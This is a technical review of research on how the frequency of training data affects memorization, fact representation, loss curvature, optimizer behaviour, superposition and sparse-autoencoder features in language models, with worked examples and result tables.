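Raising a task's frequency, which Huang and colleagues suggest as an alternative to a larger model, can worsen a model's performance on other tasks. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of the 1.28 million biographies in the training data to 30% for a 410M model, its loss on web text rose by 0.05 and its average accuracy on five general benchmarks dropped by 2.09%, yet it still memorized almost no biographies.

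They had more success when they removed some biographies but kept the biographies' total share of the text fixed, so that each remaining one appeared more often. Accuracy over the full set rose from near zero to 23.5% when they kept a quarter of the biographies, 37.5% when they kept half and 39.8% when they kept 56.25%. When they kept 62.5%, it fell back to near zero. General performance dropped by no more than 2%, the limit they had set.

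This result separates the explanations most clearly. The model's size didn't change, so neither did its expressive power or the quality of its random starting features. It memorized almost none of the 1.28 million biographies, although it could hold about 500,000 of them when each appeared 1.8 times as often. If it had merely run out of room, it would have memorized as many as it could hold. Instead, it used that room for web text, which reduced the loss more.

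Wording a fact more briefly also lets it appear more often in the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues collected real biographies from Wikipedia and added compressed versions that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. With the total share held at 10%, adding compressed versions equal to 10% of the original tokens increased the number of learned facts fourfold. At 30%, the number increased twentyfold.

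### When facts become linear

The biography experiments measured only what models answered, not how they represented the facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied how the frequency of real facts affects the way a model represents them.

A fact here has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". For some relations, one linear formula can stand in for most of the model's calculation. It takes the subject's representation s in a middle layer and predicts the representation from which the model produces the object:

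o ≈ Ws + b

The formula uses a single matrix W and vector b for the whole relation, so it should map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. Merullo and colleagues tested this by using the formula to edit a subject's representation so that the model would give a different object, such as the guitar for Miles Davis. The formula's causality score is the share of edits that worked.

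They examined about two dozen relations in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For OLMo, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, at eight points in training between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, they had only the counts for the complete training set.

Causality correlated strongly with how often the subjects and objects occurred together (r = 0.82), more strongly than with the frequency of either alone. Average causality scores were above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Smaller models may need more co-occurrences, although Merullo and colleagues caution that three models aren't enough to establish this.

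Frequency affects the model clearly enough that it can be estimated from the model. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on these measurements in OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an object appeared in GPT-J's training text were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor based on the model's confidence and accuracy. Some errors were large. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

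### Counts and rates

The thresholds in OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B did not depend on how far training had progressed. A relation that had reached the threshold after 41 billion tokens was already very likely to have a good linear formula. This seems to conflict with the biography experiments. A thousand occurrences in 41 billion tokens is one every 41 million tokens, while a thousand in 2 trillion is one every 2 billion. If the rate determined whether a model keeps a fact, the same count should help less when spread over about 50 times as much text. Taken alone, the result fits the explanation that larger models need fewer examples.

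A rough calculation, not found in either paper, suggests that both results can be right. The 70M model in the biography experiments needed to see each biography at least once every 107 million tokens or so. According to the fitted exponent, a model 100 times larger should need to see it about 200 times less often, or once every 21 billion tokens. One sighting every 2 billion tokens is about ten times as often as that, so frequency would not limit a 7B model, though the total number of sightings could. The exact figures mean little, because the calculation applies a fit on small models to a much larger one, and across different model families and kinds of facts.

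By this estimate, OLMo-7B should not be able to retain facts that occur fewer than about 90 times in 2 trillion tokens. The relation between stars and their constellations looks like a counterexample. Each pair appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the model named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five worked examples. The linear formula for this relation worked in only 44% of edits. The names themselves may help the model, since Alpha Centauri is in Centaurus, or the model may store these facts in a form that a single linear formula can't capture. A linear formula that often fails is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the facts.

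## What does the curvature of the loss show in trained networks?

The entry test uses the curvature along one rotation, from a weak common feature towards a rare one. We can write this rotation down in the linear model, where we know both features. We usually know neither feature in a language model, so researchers instead estimate the curvature along many directions in weight space, then look at which of the model's abilities depend on the sharply curved directions and which on the nearly flat ones.

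### Curvature with billions of weights

The Hessian H is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. A network with P weights has P² of them, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 7 billion weights, which is far too many to store. The curvature along a unit vector v is v·Hv, which is the corresponding eigenvalue when v is an eigenvector of H.

The curvature along a single direction doesn't require the whole matrix. The vector Hv is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the weights w move along v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

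Hv ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w))/ε

Automatic differentiation can also compute Hv without forming H. Repeated products of this kind give the largest or smallest eigenvalues.

The Hessian of a trained network's loss typically has a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, moved trained networks along the flat directions, correcting any drift in their outputs. Small networks trained to hold three bits in memory stayed above 99.9% accuracy while their internal representations changed drastically. Some of the altered networks were less robust to disturbances of their internal state, or lost the stored bits during long delays. A direction is flat only for the inputs used to measure it, so a rare task missing from those inputs could still depend on that direction.

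### An approximation that can't be negative

The Gauss–Newton approximation simplifies the Hessian by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near their current values. For a classifier or language model that uses softmax, this gives the Fisher matrix,

F = average of g gᵀ,

where g is the gradient from one example. The answer for that example comes from the model's own predicted probabilities, so the calculation needs no labels. The curvature along v is then the average of (g·v)², which is large if many examples have gradients along v or a few have very large ones.

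A square can't be negative, so the Fisher matrix never has negative curvature. It therefore can't perform the entry test, where a negative value is what lets the rare feature in. The linear model shows what the approximation loses. Near the common-only network, mixing an amount e of the rare feature into the encoder and giving the rare decoder a weight d changes the loss by about

μe² + πd² − 2π√λ · de.

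The last term exists because the rare task's output contains the product de, which is not linear in the weights. Gauss–Newton drops this term. In the worked example at width 5, the true Hessian for e and d has eigenvalues of about 0.36 and −0.05, while the Gauss–Newton version has 0.20 and 0.11. (This calculation isn't in any of the papers.) Gauss–Newton therefore makes a saddle point that the network could leave by learning the rare feature look like a minimum in e and d.

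### Splitting the matrix by layer

The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, shrinks it by treating each weight matrix separately. Let a be the activations that enter a weight matrix and g the gradients at its outputs. One example's gradient for the weights is then g aᵀ. K-FAC assumes that the activations and gradients vary independently, so it needs only two small matrices:

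A = average of a aᵀ and G = average of g gᵀ

For a weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the full Fisher block has 1.6 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and G together have 116 million.

The eigenvectors of A are directions in the input, and those of G are directions in the output. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction gives one component of the weight matrix, which maps the input direction to the output direction. Its estimated curvature is the average squared activation along the input direction times the average squared gradient along the output direction.

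### Why rare content looks flat

Because the Fisher matrix is an average over examples, the matrix for a mixture of tasks is

F = π₁F₁ + π₂F₂ + π₃F₃ + …

where each task's matrix counts according to its frequency. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 1 for every example. Its curvature in the mixture is also 1. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one example in 100,000, and 0 for all others, has a curvature of only 0.01 in the mixture. Directions that serve many examples therefore tend to be sharp and directions that serve few tend to be flat, even if a small change along a flat direction would ruin the rare example.

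K-FAC can exaggerate this. In an invented case, a common task makes up 99% of examples and a rare task makes up 1%. Each task has its own input direction and output direction, and all nonzero squared activations and gradients equal 1. The table compares the true Fisher curvature with the K-FAC estimate.

| Component reads from | Component writes to | True curvature | K-FAC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
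| Common input | Common output | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Rare input | Rare output | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Rare input | Common output | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Common input | Rare output | 0 | 0.0099 |

K-FAC multiplies two averages that each contain the factor 0.01, so the component that the rare task uses appears 100 times flatter than it is, and flatter than two components that no example uses. Real tasks share many of their directions, which makes the error smaller.

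The curvature can be small and positive even when the network isn't about to lose a feature. If a rare feature has its own direction in the linear model, the curvature along its decoder weight is 2π, which is positive however rare the task is. Setting that weight, √λ, to zero raises the loss by the feature's utility, πλ, which is half the curvature times the weight squared. So the curvature along this weight depends only on frequency, while utility also depends on the size of the weight.

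### Removing the flat components

Language models can memorize very long passages. For example, Llama 3.1 70B can produce the whole first Harry Potter book almost word for word from a short prompt, according to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the AI interpretability company Goodfire. The explainer accompanies *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether memorized text depends on the flat parts of a model's weights.

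Earlier studies found that the loss is sharply curved around individual memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging over many examples reverses this, because the loss curves sharply along different directions for each memorized example. Averaging dilutes the curvature along these directions. Merullo and colleagues write that the directions largely cancel, which is less accurate because no contribution to the Fisher matrix is negative.

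They first estimated A and G for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. At the input to layer 22's MLP, memorized passages produced 23.1% more activation than other text along the flattest half of the directions, while other text produced 26% more than memorized passages along the sharpest tenth.

They then removed the flat components from two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They ranked the components by estimated curvature, kept the highest ones that together made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. To test recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of a memorized training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could produce the last eight tokens of well-known historical quotations.

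For comparison, they tried two other ways to suppress memorized text. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off. The other method keeps only the components of each weight matrix with the largest singular values and requires no data.

| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
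| Flat components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

(Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.)

Removing the flat components worked much better on quotations than BalancedSubnet, which suggests that it affected memorized text in general and not just the passages used for tuning. But removing small singular values worked almost as well in this model, so the result is only weak evidence that curvature is the best way to find memorized text. The difference between these two edits was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit. In both cases, the researchers used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

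### Recall, arithmetic and reasoning

The edit hardly affected many reasoning tasks or questions whose answers were in the prompt. It did more damage to factual recall and arithmetic.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| TriviaQA with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
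| TriviaQA without a source text | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| PopQA (facts recalled from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and reached the same final sum, 20 + 80 + 160. It then gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

Arithmetic is not a rare kind of text, so the task's overall frequency doesn't explain the drop. Particular sums may still depend on directions that few other inputs use. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized the sums or was calculating them with narrowly used directions. They add that the flat components might contain precise and sophisticated structure.

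The results for facts are more relevant to rare content. The researchers tested 26 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. Accuracy on the most common relations changed by at most a few points, but accuracy on the relation between companies and their CEOs, one of the rarest, fell by 78% of its original value. This is consistent with the mixture formula, in which the directions for rare facts are flat.

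The ranking by frequency was only approximate. It came from an earlier study of how well linear formulas captured each relation in a related model, so facts stored in a less linear form may also have been easier to damage. The edit could also be biased against rare facts, because K-FAC can underestimate the curvature of components that only rare inputs use. The edit also ranks components by curvature alone and ignores the size of their weights, so it may delete a very useful component. The model had learned most of these facts before the edit, so the experiment doesn't show why a model fails to learn a rare fact. It does suggest that compressing a model by deleting low-curvature components would harm rare facts most, while average performance on a test might barely change.

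### Exceptions stored on top of a common rule

With images, the researchers could control exactly what a network memorized. They trained a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. The network could fit those labels only by memorizing them. Removing the flat components from the first and last layers reduced the share of these images given the memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

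So the network had kept its ability to recognize the mislabelled images, but it had also stored exceptions that overrode the usual answer. These exceptions depended on flatter components. A rare but correct exception, such as an irregular plural, might be just as vulnerable to this kind of edit.

Curvature doesn't directly measure how often an example appeared in training. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators and measured curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. This curvature began to differ between training and validation images when the models began to memorize, but it could not show how many copies of an individual image were in the training set.

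### When the order of two updates matters

Curvature also affects how one task's update changes the next. Suppose training takes a step of size η on task A and then one on task B. The first step moves the weights by −ηg_A, which changes task B's gradient by about −ηH_B g_A. In the reverse order, task A's gradient changes by about −ηH_A g_B. The two final positions therefore differ by approximately

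η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The expression in parentheses is the Lie bracket of the two tasks' gradients.

For example, take two weights x and y that both start at 0. Task A has the loss x, task B has the loss (x + y)²/2, and the learning rate η is 0.1. If the step on task A comes first, it moves the weights to (−0.1, 0), and the step on task B then moves them to (−0.09, 0.01). If the step on task B comes first, its gradient is zero, so only the step on task A moves the weights, and they end at (−0.1, 0).

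Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured this effect in language models. They worked with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each of nine models, with 82 million to 7 billion parameters, first trained for 300 steps on an equal mixture of five language tasks. They then compared the two orders for pairs of tasks and divided the distance between the endpoints by the total distance moved. For small steps, this ratio should be about ηκ, where

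κ = |H_B g_A − H_A g_B| / |g_A + g_B|.

In the seven models whose Hessian calculations passed a numerical check, the measured ratio divided by the predicted one had a median of 1.002, and 94% of 218 measurements were within 10% of the prediction. The step size at which the endpoints differed by 10% ranged from 0.000017 to 0.05. Within one model, this step size could differ about fifteenfold between pairs of tasks. In 15 of 41 cases, the order mattered at a distance where the gradient alone still accurately predicted the effect of a single update.

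The predicted and measured values in this test came from the same batches of examples. The test therefore confirms that the formula is accurate at these step sizes, but not that curvature measured on earlier batches predicts the effect of later ones.

### The forecast that failed

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko preregistered a separate test for that, fixing its rules before they saw the results. They estimated the bracket on one sample of examples, made the updates with a second and measured the effect on task losses with a third. The test used four new models, three random seeds and all ten pairs of the five tasks, for 120 cases.

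The forecast failed. In 73 of the 120 cases, the formula gave a step size outside the permitted range, which made the overall result invalid under the test's rules. The other 47 cases did not support the forecast. The median cosine between the predicted and actual difference in weights was 0.043, and the test required more than 0.50. When the bracket and the updates came from the same sample, the cosine was 0.9987, so the direction of the order effect depended almost entirely on which examples were in the batch. For the effect on the losses, the forecast had an R² of −560, far worse than always predicting no effect.

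*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) reports more success with the same bracket, using it to predict which order of training on two kinds of data works better for a target task. On Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine between gradients was 77.5% accurate, and a score based on the bracket was 16.2 percentage points more accurate. This doesn't directly contradict Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's result, because choosing the better of two orders requires only the sign of the difference, while they tried to predict its direction and size.

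Neither result tests how well a rare task survives between sightings, because a small bracket doesn't mean that the task is safe. In the earlier example with one neuron, the two tasks have equal and opposite gradients and Hessians. The bracket is zero, because a common step and a rare step lead to the same place in either order. The tasks still conflict completely, and the common one wins because it supplies more steps.

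The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, which can add an order effect proportional to η. For small steps, this can be much larger than an effect proportional to η².

### Gradient descent is slow on rare words

Because a rare task contributes little to the gradient, plain gradient descent is slow to move the weights it depends on. Adam largely avoids this problem by rescaling each weight's update. Sign descent, a simpler related method, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

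Gradient descent can take much longer to learn a rare task than a common one. Suppose each task has one weight that has to grow from 0 to 1, with a loss of π(1 − w)², where π is the task's frequency. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 0.2π at each step. It covers 90% of the distance in 22 steps if π is 50%, but needs about 11,500 steps if π is 0.1%. Sign descent in steps of 0.01 takes 90 steps in both cases.

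Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found this pattern in practice. Under gradient descent, the loss fell more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. Adam and methods based on the sign of the gradient were less affected. They reproduced the behaviour in image networks and linear models, which suggests that class imbalance causes it, rather than something peculiar to transformers or text. They also proved that, in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent converges slowly on rare classes and sign descent does not.

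### Muon and associations that share weights

Adam helps less when a rare and a common association use the same weights. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole and gives all the singular components of its update roughly the same strength. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) studied associative memory in language models, the links between a cue and what should follow it, and found that Muon learned rare associations better than Adam did.

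A matrix with four weights shows why this could happen. (The example is not from the paper.) Let it store one association that appears in 99% of examples and one that appears in 1%. In the first case, each association has a weight to itself. In the second, both are spread equally over all four weights:

common = ½ [1, 1; 1, 1] and rare = ½ [1, −1; −1, 1]

The semicolons separate the rows. At the start, the update that lowers the average loss is 0.99 times the common matrix plus 0.01 times the rare one. The entries of this sum are 0.50, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.50. Because all four are positive, sign descent increases every weight by the same amount and makes no progress on the rare association. The table shows how far one step moves the matrix along each association, ignoring the overall step size.

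| Optimizer | Separate weights: common, rare | Shared weights: common, rare |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| Sign descent | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Muon | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Sign descent does learn the rare association, but later. As the matrix learns the common association, that association's part of the gradient shrinks until the rare part determines the signs. Adam also takes the size of past gradients into account, so its behaviour would be less extreme.

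### Faster learning or a different outcome?

In these examples, the optimizer changes how soon a network learns the rare item but not whether the best weights include it. The results of Kunstner and colleagues are also about learning speed, and Muon's advantage on rare associations could come from speed alone.

The linear model has only one minimum, apart from equivalent choices of weights, so any optimizer that reaches it must keep the same features. Huang and colleagues used AdamW, and their networks still followed the staircase predicted by utility, however long they trained. Adam's advantage on rare items therefore didn't give those items a direction when the network had no room.

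Speed still matters if training ends early. In the example with two separate weights, 1,000 steps of gradient descent would leave the common weight at 1 and the rare one at about 0.18. The network would seem to have no room for the rare task, although it only needed more time or a different optimizer.

The choice of optimizer can also change the final weights. Suppose both tasks have to use the same weight, and its best value is 0 for the common task and 1 for the rare one, which makes up 10% of examples. Gradient descent with small steps settles near 0.1, which minimizes the average squared error. Sign descent on one example at a time ignores the size of the gradient, so all steps are the same size. Nine out of ten steps push the weight down, so it goes to 0 and the rare task loses even its small influence.

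The outcome can also differ when the loss has several valleys, like those of the pentagon and the double pairs in the toy model of superposition. Two optimizers that start from the same weights might reach different valleys, and more training would not necessarily bring them to the same one.

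## How are overlap and interference measured in trained models?

In a toy model, researchers choose the features, so they can read each feature's direction from the weights. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers have to measure overlap using stand-ins, such as vocabulary tokens, individual neurons, or directions that a second network has learned. The choice of stand-in affects the result, and each can hide rare features in a different way.

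### Capacity depends on the list of features

Capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature takes up, has a general formula for directions of any length:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including feature i. Shi and colleagues show that this is the same quantity as the "feature dimensionality" of Elhage and colleagues.

Two features stored in opposite directions on one neuron, with weights 1 and −1, each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If the weights differ in magnitude, the feature with the larger one has more capacity. For example, weights of 1 and −0.5 give capacities of 0.8 and 0.2.

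The weights 1 and 1 also give each feature a capacity of 1/2, so capacity can't distinguish this harmful overlap from the opposite pair, which a ReLU can separate. Shi and colleagues note that capacity also doesn't specify a decoder, how accurately that decoder reads the feature, or whether the network uses it.

A mistake in the list of features also changes the result, and we may not be able to detect it from the capacities alone. If we leave the rare feature off the list, the common feature appears to have a capacity of 1, as if no other feature used the neuron. If we list one direction twice under two names, each entry gets a capacity of 1/2, even though only one feature uses the neuron.

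### Overlap between token vectors

The vocabulary is one list that we do have for a language model. The output layer has a vector for each token, and a simple measure of overlap is the squared cosine between two vectors, averaged over all pairs:

average of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² / (|wᵢ|²|wⱼ|²)

The squared cosine similarity is 1/4 for each pair of three directions set 120 degrees apart, and 1 for an opposite pair. For random directions in m dimensions, it is about 1/m.

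In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore measured this average in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width. The data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

A value near 1/m shows that the vectors are not all crowded together, but it gives little information about how training has arranged them. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,024, random directions give an average of about 0.00098. The lower bound on interference for these numbers is 0.00096, so even the best possible arrangement would be only 2% below random.

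An average over the whole vocabulary can also hide a group of rare tokens whose vectors have come to point in similar directions. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 tokens have a cosine of 0.9 with one another. Pairs within this group make up only 0.01% of all pairs, so they raise the average by about 8%, which would be hard to notice in noisy data.

### Weak and strong superposition

To interpret these overlaps, Liu and colleagues used a version of the toy model with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. The i-th most common feature appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made the frequencies more uneven. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which at negative values pulls the length of every vector towards 1.

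They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. This threshold worked well because in networks with strong weight decay, almost all lengths were near 0 or 1.

In weak superposition, the network represents about as many features as it has dimensions (m). It represents the most frequent features and leaves out the rest, much like the linear model. The loss is approximately proportional to the summed frequency of the features left out. If α is above 1 and features far outnumber dimensions, this sum falls as 1/m^(α−1).

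In strong superposition, the network represents nearly all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/m, and the loss does too, as long as the feature frequencies are not too uneven. With α = 1.2, doubling the width m would lower the loss by about 13% in weak superposition but roughly halve it in strong superposition. In the toy models, the losses were also much lower in strong superposition at the same width.

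Frequency still mattered when every feature had a vector. The vector lengths formed two groups, one above 1 and one below it, and frequent features were more likely to be in the longer group. That group contained about m²/2 features, or around 110 of the 1,000 when the width m was 15. When the frequencies were very uneven, the frequent features also had much smaller overlaps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the angular space reserved for a feature may shrink continuously as the feature becomes rarer. A rare feature would then have a short vector and a lot of interference, instead of being either present or absent.

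One study concludes that language models are in strong superposition, because all the models it examined had far more tokens than dimensions and a nonzero vector for every token. However, a nonzero vector doesn't show that a model has learned anything about the token. The unused tokens in Gemma 3 have output vectors too, although they are never the correct answer in training.

The evidence from the loss is also indirect. Liu and colleagues found that the part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. Shi and colleagues accept this as support for a connection, but note that it doesn't identify what causes the loss to fall throughout the network. Liu and colleagues also treat each token as one feature. They call this mapping naive, and it leaves out any feature that isn't a token, such as a grammatical rule or a method of addition. They found the effects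 of frequency on length and overlap in the toy model, but for the language models they report average overlaps over the whole vocabulary.

### Neurons that recur across models

Studying individual neurons doesn't require a list of features either, but many neurons respond to a mixture of things. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. They ran two models on the same 10 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as "Rosetta Neurons" if each was the other's best match. Untrained networks produced very few matches.

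In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the total therefore multiplies the number of Rosetta Neurons by about 1.4 to 1.6, so their share falls. Image models with up to 5 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

Rosetta Neurons also became more selective in larger models. For each neuron in the Pythia models, the researchers calculated the cosine between its output weights and every token's output vector, and measured how strongly the large values were concentrated on a few tokens. This concentration rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For image models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared a single visual feature. The share of neurons that passed this test rose with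 model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of how a network divides a limited number of neurons among features. Each feature has an importance w, which reflects how much it helps to reduce the loss, and an isolation score s. The score compares the feature's signal in its best neuron with the signal from other features there. The network is assumed to maximize

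Σ w log(1 + s)

while the sum of the scores can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons. The logarithm means that each further increase in isolation helps less. At the best allocation, the marginal gain w/(1 + s) is the same for every feature with a score above zero, which is the rule that Scherlis and colleagues found for capacity. If importance falls with rank r as 1/r^β, the solution is

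s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it.

Suppose β = 2 and the cutoff is rank 10. The feature with rank 5 has a score of 3, and the one with rank 12 has a score of 0. A network with roughly four times as many neurons has its cutoff at rank 20, which raises these scores to 15 and 1.8. The feature with rank 25 still has a score of 0. As a network grows, the important features become cleaner, and less important ones begin to have neurons mostly dedicated to them.

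The number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β) for N neurons, so the observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately, which means the model can match any exponent below 1. A better test is the model's prediction that Rosetta Neurons become more selective while other neurons do not.

The model also predicts that larger networks have clean neurons for rarer material. In larger Pythia models, Rosetta Neurons responded more to code and mathematics, relative to these subjects' share of the text. All the models had trained on the same mixture and number of tokens, so greater exposure can't explain the shift. One neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters picked out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 0.98. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript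 but had no match in other models scored only 0.09.

But a specialized subject isn't necessarily rare, and importance in this model depends on more than frequency. A feature can also be present without a clean neuron, since its direction may be spread over many neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Given an activation vector x, it calculates

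z = ReLU(Wx + b)

and then rebuilds the vector as

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a dictionary entry, and zᵢ is how strongly that entry is active. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as x has dimensions. In the basic version, training minimizes

|x − x′|² + c(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes activity, with a weight c that the researchers choose, so that only a few entries are active on each input. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, motivates this sparsity by noting that a large dataset may cover many concepts, but a single sentence or image usually contains only a few.

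Accurate reconstruction of activations doesn't guarantee that the dictionary entries are the model's own features. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them, since one entry for their sum rebuilds the activations just as well. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

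### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features a layer holds. They add up each entry's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives the entry's share q. The number of effective features is then

F = e^H, where H = −Σ q ln q.

The effective number of features is F = e^H, where H is the entropy of the entries' shares of the total activity. If four entries are equally active, F is 4. If one entry has 97% of the activity and three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Superposition is measured by dividing F by the number of neurons, and the result is above 1 if the layer has more effective features than neurons.

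In a test on 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons each, estimates from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the toy models' weights. An older measure, based on the sum of the squared weights, worked on the toy models' weights but failed on the sparse autoencoders' weights.

The measured feature count, F, depends on how researchers train the sparse autoencoder. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, F levelled off as the autoencoder's dictionary grew if the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer parts. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way instead of treating it as a literal number of features.

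Rare features have very little effect on F. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 entries were active at least occasionally, but the paper's text gives only 5,600 effective features. (A figure caption gives 10,000 for the same layer, which would be about 20 per neuron instead of 11.) If a layer has 1,000 equally active features, adding one with a millionth of the total activity raises F by less than 0.01, so losing hundreds of such features would barely change F.

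The count for Pythia-70M stopped changing after about 20,000 samples. This suggests that the sample was large enough to capture common features, but it could still have missed rare ones, because a feature that occurs once in a million tokens has only a 2% chance of appearing in 20,000 tokens.

The table applies three measures to two features on one neuron. In the second row, one feature is 100 times rarer than the other, as in the earlier toy example, and the dictionary is assumed to find every distinct direction.

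| Arrangement | Capacity of each feature | Squared cosine | Effective features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, equally common | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Opposite directions, one 100 times rarer | 1/2 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Same direction, equally common | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Capacity and squared cosine are the same in all three rows. Only the effective count distinguishes the last row, where the dictionary finds a single direction. But the effective count is also almost the same when two features share the neuron successfully and one of them is rare.

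### Why a dictionary can miss rare features

A sparse autoencoder has a limited number of entries and trains on text with the same uneven frequencies as the model's own training data. Rare and common features therefore compete for its entries, much as tasks compete for directions in the model.

A short calculation (not taken from any of the papers) shows what determines which features get an entry. Suppose a feature appears in a share π of inputs, always with strength a, and doesn't overlap with any other entry. Without an entry of its own, each appearance costs a² in reconstruction error. With one, the best activity is a − c/2, and the average loss falls by

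π(a − c/2)².

This is the equivalent of a feature's utility in the linear model. If the dictionary has room for only some features, those with the highest values get entries. A very rare feature may therefore not get one, even if it is strong. A feature with strength below c/2 doesn't get an entry in a dictionary of any size, because the penalty outweighs the gain.

A rare feature may be at a disadvantage both because it appears less often and because its vector is shorter. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, rare features tended to have shorter vectors. With c = 0.2, a common feature of strength 1 gains 0.81 per appearance. A feature that is 100 times rarer and half as strong gains 0.16 per appearance, so its total gain from an entry is about 500 times smaller.

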